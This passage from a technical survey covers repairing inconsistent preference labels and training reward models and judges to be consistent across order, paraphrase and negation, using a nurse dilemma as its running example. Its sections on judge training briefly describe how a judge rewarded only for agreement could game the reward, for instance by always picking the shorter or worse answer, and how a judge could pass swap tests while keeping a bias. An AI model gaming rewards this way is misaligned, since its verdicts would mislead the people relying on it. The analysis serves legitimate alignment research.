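In the nurse case, the labels favored reporting for two versions of the question and speaking privately for one, and the fourth was labeled a tie. The developer can drop the case, change the labels that don't fit, label every version a tie or replace the labels with a probability.

A softened label records a probability $q$ that reporting is better. If $g$ is the reward model's score for reporting minus its score for speaking privately, the training loss for the pair is

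$$-\big[q\log\sigma(g)+(1-q)\log\sigma(-g)\big],$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(g)=q$. A flipped label is the special case $q=1$, and a tie is $q=0.5$.

| Repair | What the dataset records | Score gap learned from this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Nothing | None |
| Flip | Reporting is better, in all four versions | As large as training allows |
| Merge | A tie | 0 |
| Soften | Reporting is better with probability 0.56 | 0.24 |

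Flipping distorts this case most, because four identical labels push the reward model toward certainty when the stance estimate only slightly favored reporting. Merging comes much closer to the estimate here, but it would erase a stronger preference, and it treats a labeler who can't rank the options as one who finds them equal. Dropping avoids a false label, but across a whole dataset it removes the contested cases. Softening keeps the strength of the preference but needs many answers per case to estimate $q$.

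Some contradictory labels need no repair. If a dataset contains two opposite labels for the same pair, a pointwise reward model minimizes its loss by giving both options the same score, as it would for a tie. Such labels are a bigger problem for a pairwise judge, because it can learn a different winner for each order of the options.

### The cheapest consistent set of labels

Flipping also requires a way to choose which labels to flip. Weighted MaxSAT (short for maximum satisfiability) is a standard method for this kind of problem. Each label has a cost for changing it, and a program called a solver finds the cheapest set of changes that satisfies all the rules. If $y_i$ is an original label, $z_i$ the repaired one and $c_i$ the cost of changing it, the solver finds

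$$\min_z \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}\{z_i\neq y_i\}\quad\text{subject to the rules}.$$

In the nurse case, the size of the log-odds is a natural penalty because it is high for lopsided answers and zero for an even split.

| Question | First option | What the majority answer implies | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | Reporting | Reporting is better | 1.386 |
| Which is better? | Speaking privately | Tie | 0 |
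| Which is worse? | Reporting | Speaking privately is better | 0.847 |
| Which is worse? | Speaking privately | Reporting is better | 0.405 |

Order and negation invariance require all four versions to have the same winner. If the winner is reporting, only the third label changes, for a penalty of 0.847, whereas the penalty for speaking privately is $1.386+0.405=1.791$. The solver therefore returns reporting.

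The two costs differ by 0.944, four times the stance estimate of 0.236, because both calculations add up the same four log-odds. For a single pair, weighted MaxSAT therefore picks the option that the stance estimate favors but discards the strength of the preference. If the whole survey were repeated with 30 answers per version, it would favor speaking privately about 12% of the time. A developer could record a tie or a softened label when the costs differ only slightly.

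The result also depends on which versions of the question the developer asked. Without the third version, the remaining answers would not contradict each other, and the solver would choose reporting without overriding any of them.

A solver becomes useful when rules link different comparisons. Suppose the nurse could also do nothing, and the dataset contains these labels:

- Reporting is better than speaking privately (cost of changing it: 0.9).
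- Speaking privately is better than doing nothing (2.0).
- Doing nothing is better than reporting (0.4).

Each label looks reasonable alone, but together they form a cycle. The smallest repair is to flip the last label, which ranks reporting first and doing nothing last. A majority vote on each pair would not detect the cycle. Checking every possible set of labels by hand soon becomes impossible as the number of options grows. Ten options have 45 pairs and more than 35 trillion possible sets of labels, of which only about 3.6 million are free of cycles.

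### REFLEX and strongly held errors

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) used weighted MaxSAT to repair a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. In one example, the model rated as true both the claim that giraffes give live birth and the claim that spiders do, with higher confidence in the claim about spiders.

The REFLEX system turns each possible answer into a statement and asks the model for reasons that would support it. It then asks the model to label each reason true or false, and repeats the process for the reasons themselves. It also adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. The penalty for changing a label is larger if the model is confident in it. Most rules can also be broken for a penalty, so the solver can drop a bad rule instead of changing a label.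 In the example, the solver rejected the claim about spiders, which conflicted with the model's other labels.

On three datasets, the solver raised the share of applicable rules that the beliefs satisfied from 86–88% to 96–97%, as expected, since it is designed to satisfy those rules. Accuracy is a more informative test, and it changed by one percentage point or less on each dataset. Removing the negation rule reduced consistency the most, from 96.1% to 90.4% on a development set.

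The solver can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In one example, the model correctly rejected the claim that river deltas could always provide freshwater, but it assigned high confidence to the claims that deltas are reservoirs and that a reservoir could always provide freshwater. The solver resolved the contradiction with the smallest total penalty by accepting the false conclusion. Kassner and colleagues reviewed 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and found that about 30% involved false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct.

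Relying on confidence to repair moral labels is risky for the same reason. In the nurse case, changing the 80% label for reporting carries the largest penalty, even though most of that 80% came from the form of the question.

REFLEX's negation rule would also need adjusting for moral statements. The rule that exactly one statement is true works for "the sky is blue" and "the sky is not blue", but "should" and "should not" can both be false, so the correct rule for them is that at most one is true.

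### Delphi's moral constraints

The 2025 journal paper on Delphi does apply logical constraints to moral judgments, but to the model's answers rather than its training labels. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, added a reasoning system, Delphi-Hybrid, to the model described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*

Given an act such as "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi-Hybrid writes paraphrases and splits the act into parts. It collects verdicts on all of them from Delphi and from rules based on ten moral principles, such as "do not kill". It then links the verdicts that contradict each other, uses MaxSAT to decide which to keep, and takes a majority vote among those kept.

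Let $x_i=1$ if the system keeps verdict $i$, and let $w_i$ be that verdict's weight. For each contradictory pair, $x_{ij}$ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two verdicts. The solver maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{(i,j)}x_{ij},\qquad x_{ij}\le 2-x_i-x_j.$$

Delphi's verdicts on the original act and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all others have a weight of 1. With these weights, the formula doesn't enforce framing invariance. If Delphi gives opposite verdicts on an act and one paraphrase, keeping both scores 6, while dropping one scores only $3+1=4$, so the solver keeps the contradiction. Dropping a verdict of weight 3 raises the score only if it resolves at least four contradictions. Otherwise, the final vote has to resolve them.

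Delphi-Hybrid raised accuracy by 3.7% on a set of morally charged questions that were hard for Delphi, and lowered it by 2.0% on a sample of ordinary questions. The gain can't be credited to consistency alone, because the ten principles also gave the system moral guidance that Delphi didn't have.

Jiang and colleagues used a logical rule to create new training labels rather than to repair existing ones. They took judgments such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", replaced "kind" with "rude", and trained Delphi to agree with the original and disagree with the new version. This inference is sound because an act can't be both kind and rude in the same respect. The reverse inference, from "not rude" to "kind", would fail because an act can be neither.

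### A solver with no rules to enforce

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) used weighted MaxSAT to combine comments on 600 contested Reddit disputes. GPT-5.1 recorded whether each comment attributed harm, intent, empathy and an apology to the poster. GPT-5.1 also rated the quality of the comment's reasoning, which set the comment's weight. The solver chose a yes or no for each of the four attributes, and a fixed table turned those answers into a verdict. For example, intentional harm always meant the poster was at fault.

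The new verdicts differed from Reddit's, which follow the top-voted comment, in 62% of disputes. Three reviewers judged 50 disputes without seeing Reddit's verdict or the solver's answers on the four attributes, and the new verdicts matched theirs 86% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often Reddit's verdicts matched the reviewers'.

Logical consistency can't explain these changes, because no rule connects the four attributes. When each attribute can vary freely, the optimal solution is the weighted majority vote on each one. The 62% therefore comes from the weights, the choice of attributes and the verdict table. Munir and colleagues note that the solver can't correct GPT-5.1's mistakes in reading the comments. Human reviewers accepted the model's reading of 81% of a sample of 400.

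### REPAIR, step by step

Liu and colleagues designed REPAIR for datasets with several options per prompt. It has four steps:

1. For each option, subtract losses from wins and divide by the number of comparisons it appears in. This is its win-loss rate.
2. Rank the options by win-loss rate.
3. Discard the old comparisons and generate a new one for every pair with different ranks.
4. For each new comparison, add a negated version with the opposite answer.

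Suppose the nurse could also alter the patient's chart to hide the error, and the dataset contains the earlier circle of labels plus one more, "reporting is better than altering the chart".

| Option | Wins | Losses | Win-loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Speak privately | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alter the chart | 0 | 1 | −1 |

REPAIR would now generate five comparisons. Reporting beats the other three options, and speaking privately and doing nothing each beat altering the chart. This flips the label that put doing nothing above reporting and adds two comparisons that no labeler made. It also drops the sensible label that speaking privately is better than doing nothing, because those two options have the same win-loss rate. MaxSAT could have removed the circle by changing one label.

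Other ranking methods avoid some of these losses. The Bradley-Terry model uses indirect evidence, such as A beating B and B beating C, and gave slightly better results than win-loss rates in one of Liu and colleagues' tests. But it rarely produces exact ties, so it can create a preference between options that labelers never compared.

With only two options, REPAIR amounts to a majority vote, because there is no third option through which to compare them indirectly. REPAIR also assumes that the comparisons reflect a single ranking. If they come from people with different moral views, the combined comparisons can form a circle even though each person is consistent, and REPAIR will replace a real disagreement with a ranking that perhaps nobody holds.

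### What REPAIR changed

Liu and colleagues tested REPAIR on people's comparisons of text summaries. The labels were already quite consistent, so the researchers flipped a random 10% to simulate noise. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a pairwise judge on different versions of the data and tested it on 200 items. "No circles" in the table is the share of sampled sets of five summaries in which the judge's preferences were never circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

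| Training data | Agreement with people | No circles | Same choice in both orders | Opposite answer to negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy labels | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| REPAIR with negated comparisons | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Negation consistency improved only when the training data included negated comparisons, which raised it from 60.8% to 87.9%. Training on perfectly consistent "better" labels did not improve consistency on "worse" questions. The 27-point gain is far too large to be chance, but the test probably used the same form of question as the training data, so the gain may not carry over to questions such as "which is more harmful?"

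REPAIR's effect on order consistency is harder to judge. Training on the noisy labels accounted for 18 of the 21 points gained. But REPAIR had also doubled the number of comparisons, so Liu and colleagues ran another test with datasets of equal size. Training on the noisy labels then raised order consistency from 68.2% to 79.6%, and REPAIR raised it to 88.9%, so the noisy labels accounted for only about half the gain.

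REPAIR looks better in this second test, but the result also raises doubts about the first. Training on what seems to be the same noisy data gave 88.4% in one test and 79.6% in the other. That difference is three times REPAIR's advantage in the table, so a gain of a few points in a single run is weak evidence that the method helps.

REPAIR didn't make the judge agree with people more often. Agreement was 70.1% with REPAIR and 70.3% without it. In the equal-sized test, it was 69.1% with REPAIR and 71.3% without it. With 200 test items, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Still, if REPAIR had corrected many noisy labels, agreement should have risen.

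A test on ranking search results showed a similar pattern. Negated comparisons raised negation consistency from 63.1% to 85.5%, while agreement with the reference rankings stayed at about 75%. Those rankings came from GPT-3.5, not people.

Neither dataset was about morality, and moral labels may be harder to repair. Random flips tend to cancel out when each option appears in several comparisons, but if the wording always favors the same option, REPAIR would include that bias in its ranking.

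### Internal Coherence Maximization

MaxSAT and REPAIR both start from existing labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model label a dataset without learning from human labels. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that fit together well according to a pretrained model, one trained to predict text but not to act as a chatbot.

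ICM gives a labeled dataset $D$ the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labels})-I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. It is high when the model assigns a high probability to each label, given the other examples and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions.

For comparisons, the logical rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. This rule allows both to be false, as in a tie. But in a worked example, Wen and colleagues require the two labels to differ, which rules out ties.

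The search works like this:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, try every consistent combination of the two and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the drop gets larger and the search goes on.
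5. Repeat from step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor starting point. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 1.4% chance after 2,000 steps.

Step 3 is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is weak. At the usual starting value of $\alpha=50$, raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 2.7 to the score, while a contradiction subtracts only 1 or 2, depending on how the pairs are counted. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score without this step left many contradictions.

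Wen and colleagues also tested ICM without the logical rule. On Alpaca, where the model judges which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels easy to predict but useless. On TruthfulQA, a set of claims that are each true or false, this rarely happened, and the results were only moderately worse. The logical rule therefore mainly prevents this collapse, and they credit mutual predictability for most of ICM's success.

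On Alpaca, a model trained on ICM's labels agreed with the majority view of four people 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for one trained on crowd workers' labels. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

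### ICM on moral judgments

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments with four open-weight models. On a sample from Norm Bank, the crowd judgments used to train Delphi, ICM's labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time. Labels obtained by asking the pretrained models or their chatbot versions directly matched less often.

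Most of these tests involve judging whether a claim about one act is true, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". The only comparisons were in a utilitarian task, where the goal is to pick the more pleasant of two experiences. ICM did worst there, with accuracy rising from 52% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49% to 60% for Mistral-7B. On everyday moral judgments, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% and from 67% to 96%, respectively. ICM's success with moral claims is therefore weak evidence that it can produce good comparison labels.

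Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model without human labels. They used ICM to label 4,000 of about 199,000 examples, trained a first model on those labels, used it to label the rest, and trained the final model on the full set. The final model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate on held-out Norm Bank judgments, which they describe as close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. This is lower than the accuracy of ICM's own labels in the earlier test, perhaps because the final model learned the first model's errors.

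They then used both reward models to train assistants. The assistant trained without human labels won 71.7% of direct comparisons with the other, but the paper doesn't explain who or what judged them, so it is hard to know what the winning assistant did better.

ICM also reduced social bias on a test that pairs 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. With ICM, the models wrongly denied a right or accepted a violation of one in 4.1% of cases, compared with about 12% for the pretrained models and 10% for the chatbots. The test probably suits ICM especially well, because the correct answer for each right is the same for every group and mutual predictability rewards giving similar statements the same label.

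In all these tests, "accurate" means matching a reference label. Norm Bank's reference labels come mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States. Alizadeh and colleagues also didn't measure whether the resulting reward model's verdicts stay consistent when a question is reworded or negated.

### Why coherent labels can be wrong

The logical rules give no reason to prefer a moral view over its exact opposite. If a set of comparisons satisfies order invariance, negation invariance and the ban on circles, it still satisfies all three after every label is reversed. Each pair still has one winner regardless of order, "worse" is still the opposite of "better", and a reversed ranking is still a ranking.

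Wen and colleagues give an example with this structure. One pair of claims ranks lying and honesty by harmlessness in opposite orders, and a second pair does the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless is consistent, but so is labeling lying and cheating as more harmless. ICM selects the first set of labels only because it fits the model's existing concept of "harmless".

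An older method, CCS, looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that satisfies simple consistency rules, but the rules don't determine which end of the pattern means "true". Wen and colleagues therefore scored it both ways and reported the better result. Even so, it reached only 53% on Alpaca, where guessing would give about 50%.

People can also give consistent labels that are wrong. In another of Wen and colleagues' tests, annotators read pairs of blog posts and judged which one a man had written. Their labels never contradicted each other, but only 60% were correct.

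Mutual predictability helps only if the model already represents the right concept. To show this, Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They instructed ICM only to judge which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than chance. The model may have had a coherent view of what makes a poem good, but nothing in the task indicated that mentioning the sun made a poem better.

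Moral labels can depend on similar local choices. Suppose a hospital has decided that nurses must report even harmless errors, because the reports help it find unsafe procedures. A model could label thousands of cases coherently but contradict this policy by favoring a private conversation as kinder and harmless. The hospital would have to state its policy in the prompt or provide labels that reflect it.

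## Training reward models and judges to ignore order

A developer who can't ask about every case in every version can still limit the effects of position bias during training. How much bias needs correcting depends partly on the order in which labelers saw the answers.

### What biased labels do to a pointwise model

A pointwise reward model can't favor the first answer, because it never sees an order, but it learns from labelers who do. In the nurse case, the estimates for the "better" question were a score gap of 0.693 in favor of reporting and an equal pull toward whichever option came first. Training sets the model's gap $g$ so that $\sigma(g)$ matches the share of labels that favor reporting. The result depends on how often reporting came first:

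| Labels with reporting first | Share favoring reporting | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Three-quarters | 0.725 | 0.97 |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| None | 0.50 | 0 |

A fixed order therefore doubles the gap or erases it. Random order avoids both errors but still leaves the gap too small. If $s$ is the true gap and $b$ is the pull toward the first option,

$$\sigma(g)=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(s+b)+\sigma(s-b)\big]=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(1.386)+\sigma(0)\big]=\tfrac12(0.80+0.50)=0.65,$$

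whereas a labeler with no position bias would favor reporting with probability $\sigma(0.693)=0.67$. The logistic curve flattens as it moves away from 0.50. The pull therefore adds less when it helps the leading option (from 0.67 to 0.80) than it takes away when it works against that option (from 0.67 to 0.50).

Solving for the learned gap gives

$$g=s-\log\frac{1+e^{s}\cosh b}{e^{s}+\cosh b}.$$

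For a positive $s$, the amount lost grows with $s$ but never exceeds $\log\cosh b$, which is 0.22 here. Near-ties lose the largest share of their gap, about 11%. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this shrinkage, because it isn't sampling error. The shrinkage could matter most when one reward model scores several kinds of answers. If position sways labelers more on moral cases than on questions of style, the model will understate moral preferences relative to stylistic ones.

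If the dataset records which answer came first, the developer can avoid the shrinkage by adding Davidson and Beaver's order term to the score gap during training and dropping it afterward. However, labelers may differ in their bias. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes a linear model with a separate position bias for each crowd worker, but reports that this model performed poorly compared with the paper's own method.

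### Fitting the asymmetry

A reward model can also learn how its labels lean when the labels have more than two grades. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on labels that run from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their model learns thresholds that divide the range of score gaps into grades. With three grades and a gap $g$ in favor of the first answer, the probabilities are

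$$P(\text{worse})=\sigma(\zeta_{-}-g),\qquad P(\text{better})=1-\sigma(\zeta_{+}-g),$$

and the rest is the probability of a tie.

The symmetric version of the model requires thresholds that mirror each other, such as −0.5 and 0.5. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the answers reverses the grade and changes nothing else. The asymmetric version learns each threshold separately, so it can account for a constant position bias. A bonus of 0.693 for the first answer would move the two thresholds to −1.19 and −0.19. With that bonus, labelers would prefer the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time and the second 23% of the time, but the model could still give both the same score. This works only if the dataset lists the answers in the order that labelers saw them.

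The symmetric version won 10 of 12 comparisons across three base models, two training datasets and two benchmarks, with an average lead of 3.5 points. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. But the symmetric version has half as many thresholds to learn, so it may have won because it fitted less noise. Comparing the learned thresholds on the two sides would test symmetry more directly.

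They also shifted labels by one grade to imitate badly calibrated labelers. Shifting every label hardly changed the model's benchmark scores, and they credit the thresholds for this. However, the unshifted score they use for comparison (0.843) matches the score of the symmetric version, whose thresholds can't absorb a shift toward one position. The test is therefore weak evidence that the method handles position bias.

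### Subtracting the swapped score

A pairwise judge needs a different fix, because it does see the order. Let $s(a,b)$ be its score for the first answer over the second when $a$ comes first. The developer can run the judge in both orders and subtract:

$$d(a,b)=s(a,b)-s(b,a).$$

Swapping the answers now only reverses the sign of $d$, since $d(b,a)=-d(a,b)$. This property is called antisymmetry. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that preference labels already have it, because swapping the answers and reversing the label gives an equivalent comparison.

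If a judge scores only by position and always gives the first answer a 2, then $d(a,b)=2-2=0$, a tie. In the nurse case, halving the difference restores the original scale and gives a gap of 0.693, the same gap that Davidson and Beaver's order term gives.

The subtraction works even if the position bias varies from case to case, because it removes whatever part of the score is the same in both orders. It doesn't remove other biases, so a judge that favors the longer answer in both orders will still favor it after the subtraction.

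Antisymmetry also doesn't rule out circular preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a model that turns each answer into a vector and compares vectors with an antisymmetric formula. In the simplest case, each answer is a point on a circle at angle $\theta$, and the score for $a$ over $b$ is $\sin(\theta_a-\theta_b)$. If reporting is at 240°, speaking privately at 120° and doing nothing at 0°, then reporting beats speaking privately, speaking privately beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats reporting, each by 0.87. A pointwise Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle, which is an advantage if the cycle is a mistake but a drawback if it reflects real disagreement among labelers. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of model to training language models.

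### Swap-pair rewards for image judges

The best evidence for antisymmetric scoring comes from images. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (November 2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues showed a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, pairs of images in both orders and asked which image was better. They then added up the log-odds for each image, which amounts to the subtraction above. They left the judge unchanged and used its verdicts to train an image generator. The generator made eight images for each prompt, and each image's reward depended on how many of the others it beat.

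When the judge saw each pair in only one order, the image shown first won 62.5% of the time. Images made earlier in a group were always shown first, so the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image to 0.376 for the last. Part of the reward therefore depended on when the generator made an image rather than on its quality. When the judge saw each pair in both orders, the average reward was 0.50 at every position in the group.

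The table shows how often an automatic preference score favored the trained generator's images over the original generator's:

| Reward | After 200 steps | After 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Both orders, counting votes | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Both orders, adding log-odds | 66.4% | 74.3% |

Asking the judge about each pair in both orders accounted for only a small part of the gain. Counting votes produces a tie whenever the two orders give different winners, which happened on 45% of pairs among the top images in one dataset. Adding the log-odds can still pick a winner in those cases because they reflect how strongly the judge favored each image.

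Human raters also preferred the generator trained on summed log-odds to the one-order version, but only 54.6% of the time. They preferred it to the vote-counting version 53.1% of the time, which is compatible with no difference.

Showing a judge more than two options at once creates a problem that swapping their order doesn't solve. In tests of five judges, Chang and colleagues added an image that the judge judged worse than the leading ones. The winner changed more often when they varied which bad image they added than when they used near-identical copies of one bad image, by 22 to 31 percentage points. Most of this effect remained after averaging over several orders for the two judges they checked. A moral judge that sees all of the nurse's options together could have the same weakness.

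### Penalizing asymmetry

Subtraction doubles the number of evaluations, so some developers try to train the judge to ignore order. They usually start by randomizing the order of the training pairs, as *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) does. But a judge can favor neither position on average and still change its verdict on individual pairs when the answers are swapped. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), the rate at which a judge preferred the first answer settled near 50% overall during training, but it kept varying between batches until the developers added a weight aimed at position bias.

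Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, put both orders of each pair in the same batch and penalize any mismatch. Their judge answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether one answer is better than another. Let $p_{ab}$ be the probability of "yes" when the question is whether $a$ is better than $b$, and $q_{ba}$ the probability of "no" when the question is whether $b$ is better than $a$. The training loss is

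$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}+0.1\cdot\frac1N\sum\,(p_{ab}-q_{ba})^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual loss for disagreeing with the labels.

The penalty is small. If a judge gave reporting probabilities of 0.80 and 0.50 in the two orders, the penalty would add $0.1\times0.30^2=0.009$ to the loss, compared with an average ordinary loss of about 0.46 if the label favored reporting. Xu and colleagues deliberately keep the weight small to let some difference between the positions remain. When they use the judge as a reward, they average both orders, which guarantees that two identical answers tie at exactly 0.50.

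On Xu and colleagues' main test set, the judge was 68.3% accurate in one order and 68.4% in the other, compared with 65.8% for a pointwise model. Its verdicts could still have changed with the order in anywhere from 0.1% to 63% of pairs, because it could have been right about different pairs in each order. On unfamiliar prompts, it was 74.4% accurate in one order and 70.5% in the other, so its verdict must have depended on order in at least 3.9% of pairs. Xu and colleagues report neither a flip rate nor results for a version trained without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty helped.

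### Rewarding only two correct verdicts

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It uses reinforcement learning to train judges that reason before giving a verdict. In one version, the judge gets a reward of 1 only if it picks the better answer in both orders.

A judge that always picks the first answer would be right half the time, so its average reward would be 0.5 under an ordinary accuracy reward. Under J1's rule, which rewards a judge only when it is right in both orders, it would receive nothing. The rule also gives a larger reward for improving the weaker order. If a judge is right 80% of the time in one order and, independently, 50% in the other, its expected reward is 0.40. Raising the 50% by ten percentage points adds 0.08, while raising the 80% by the same amount adds only 0.05.

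Whitehouse and colleagues compared this rule with simpler training on about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. All the judges in the table started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The "right in neither" column follows from the reported accuracies.

| Training | Average accuracy in one order | Right in both | Right in neither | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 21.4% | 44.1% |
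| Random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 22.4% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, ordinary reward | 58.8% | 39.1% | 21.5% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, J1's rule | 58.3% | 43.9% | 27.3% | 28.7% |

Showing the judge both orders alone barely changed the flip rate. Adding J1's rule cut the flip rate by 8 points but didn't make the judge more accurate, because the added consistency was about as often wrong as right. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it judged correctly in neither order rose by 5.8.

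With the rule, the share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders also rose from 42.0% to 45.4%, but that difference is only about 12 pairs and could easily be due to chance.

A pointwise version of J1 is more consistent than the pairwise versions, but it doesn't seem to be more accurate at picking the better answer. It ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly and gave tied scores to 9.4%, so it beat the best pairwise version by 10 points on the stricter measure. If its ties were broken at random, it would be right 58.5% of the time, almost exactly the pairwise judges' accuracy in a single order.

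### Rewarding agreement alone

J1's rule is hard to game because it rewards agreement between the two orders only when the verdicts are also correct. A judge rewarded for agreement alone could earn full reward by always picking the shorter answer, or always picking the worse one.

Even a mixed reward can favor agreement over accuracy. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, give each verdict 1 point if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. They then add $\lambda$ points if the verdicts in the two orders match and subtract $\lambda$ if they don't. Leaving aside small rewards for length and format, the totals for a pair of verdicts are:

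- Both correct: $2+2\lambda$
- One correct: $-2\lambda$
- Both wrong: $-2+2\lambda$

If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, two matching mistakes are rewarded more than one correct verdict and one mistake. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) guards against this by giving less credit to groups of answers that are consistently wrong. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy, agreement and accuracy in both orders separately, which at least lets readers see when agreement rises while accuracy falls.

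In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a judge on its own verdicts, which is a riskier approach. The judge compares each pair of answers eight times in the same order. The label combines its majority verdict with its verdicts from earlier rounds of training, and the judge earns a reward for matching that label. It earns a smaller reward for written critiques that resemble the others. Nothing in this scheme discourages position bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer would match its own label every time.

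Even so, the trained judge did better when Liang and colleagues tested it in both orders. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | RewardBench, one order | RewardBench, right in both | JudgeBench, right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 69.7% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 80.0% | 71.4% | 51.1% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% |

On RewardBench, ConsistRM raised the judge's accuracy by 1.7 points when each pair was shown in one order, and by 4.5 points when the judge had to be right in both orders. Most of the second gain came from more consistent answers, as the share of pairs the judge got right in the tested order but wrong after a swap fell from 8.9% to 6.1%. It's unclear why this happened, since ConsistRM has no training term for order. Sampling the same question repeatedly may have made the judge's reasoning steadier in general.

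The ablations give only a partial answer. With Qwen3-8B, removing the verdicts from earlier rounds lowered the average over five benchmarks by about 3 points, while removing either the current majority verdict or the critique reward lowered it by just over 1. Most of those benchmarks used a single order. In another test, with Qwen3-4B, Liang and colleagues replaced the critique reward with one based on how certain the model was about the tokens it generated. The score on JudgeBench fell from 56.1% to about 50%. They attribute the drop to the judge learning to be confidently wrong.

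The method uses human labels to filter its training data, although the paper describes it as free of human labels. The filter removes pairs that the judge already got right all eight times, and the method might be less stable without it.

A judge can therefore give more consistent verdicts across orders and still be unfair or inaccurate, as *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) warns. Reporting how often a judge is right in both orders, in only one, and in neither would make it much easier to see what a training method changed.

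### FairJudge

Training on swapped answers doesn't prove that a judge ignores order either. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varied the order, length and format of answers and trained a judge to prefer verdicts that these changes didn't affect. But it reports no test that swaps the answers and counts how many verdicts change.

FairJudge reports how often the judge's separate scores for two answers match its direct comparison of them. This rate rose from 60.6% for the original model to 65.5%, so the two methods still conflicted in about a third of cases. The judge's agreement with human labels on another test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the training stage aimed at order and similar biases, agreement was 75.7%, so that stage added about one point, but its effect on position bias is unknown.

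The final training stage includes a "consistency" reward, but in pairwise comparisons the judge earns it by matching reference scores. Yang and colleagues therefore reward correctness in these comparisons. This avoids rewarding consistent mistakes, but the result is only as good as the reference scores.

### Using these methods on moral comparisons

None of these studies tested its method on moral comparisons. The closest benchmark is RewardBench, which includes some safety questions, but ConsistRM's both-order result combines those with chat and reasoning questions.

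J1's method would be hard to transfer to moral preferences because it requires knowing which answer is better. Whitehouse and colleagues knew because they created the worse answers themselves, for example by having a model respond to a distorted version of the prompt. Nobody can construct a worse answer this way for the nurse's choice between reporting and speaking privately, so a developer would have to rely on labelers. If the labels came only from people who saw reporting first, J1's rule would train the judge to choose reporting in both orders. The judge would then pass every swap test while reproducing the labelers' position bias. The rule also gives no reward for recognizing a tie.

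Subtracting the swapped score doesn't require a correct answer, and it turns a choice based only on position into a tie. It is probably safer for contested moral cases, even though each comparison takes twice as much compute.

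## Training reward models to agree across paraphrase and negation

Two answers have only two possible orders, so a developer can test both and cancel the effect of order. Wording is harder because nobody can list every equivalent description of the nurse's choice. A developer has to train on some rewordings and hope that the reward model learns to treat the others as equivalent too. The usual method is consistency regularization, which adds a penalty to the training loss when a model treats equivalent inputs differently.

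### Turning a logical rule into a loss

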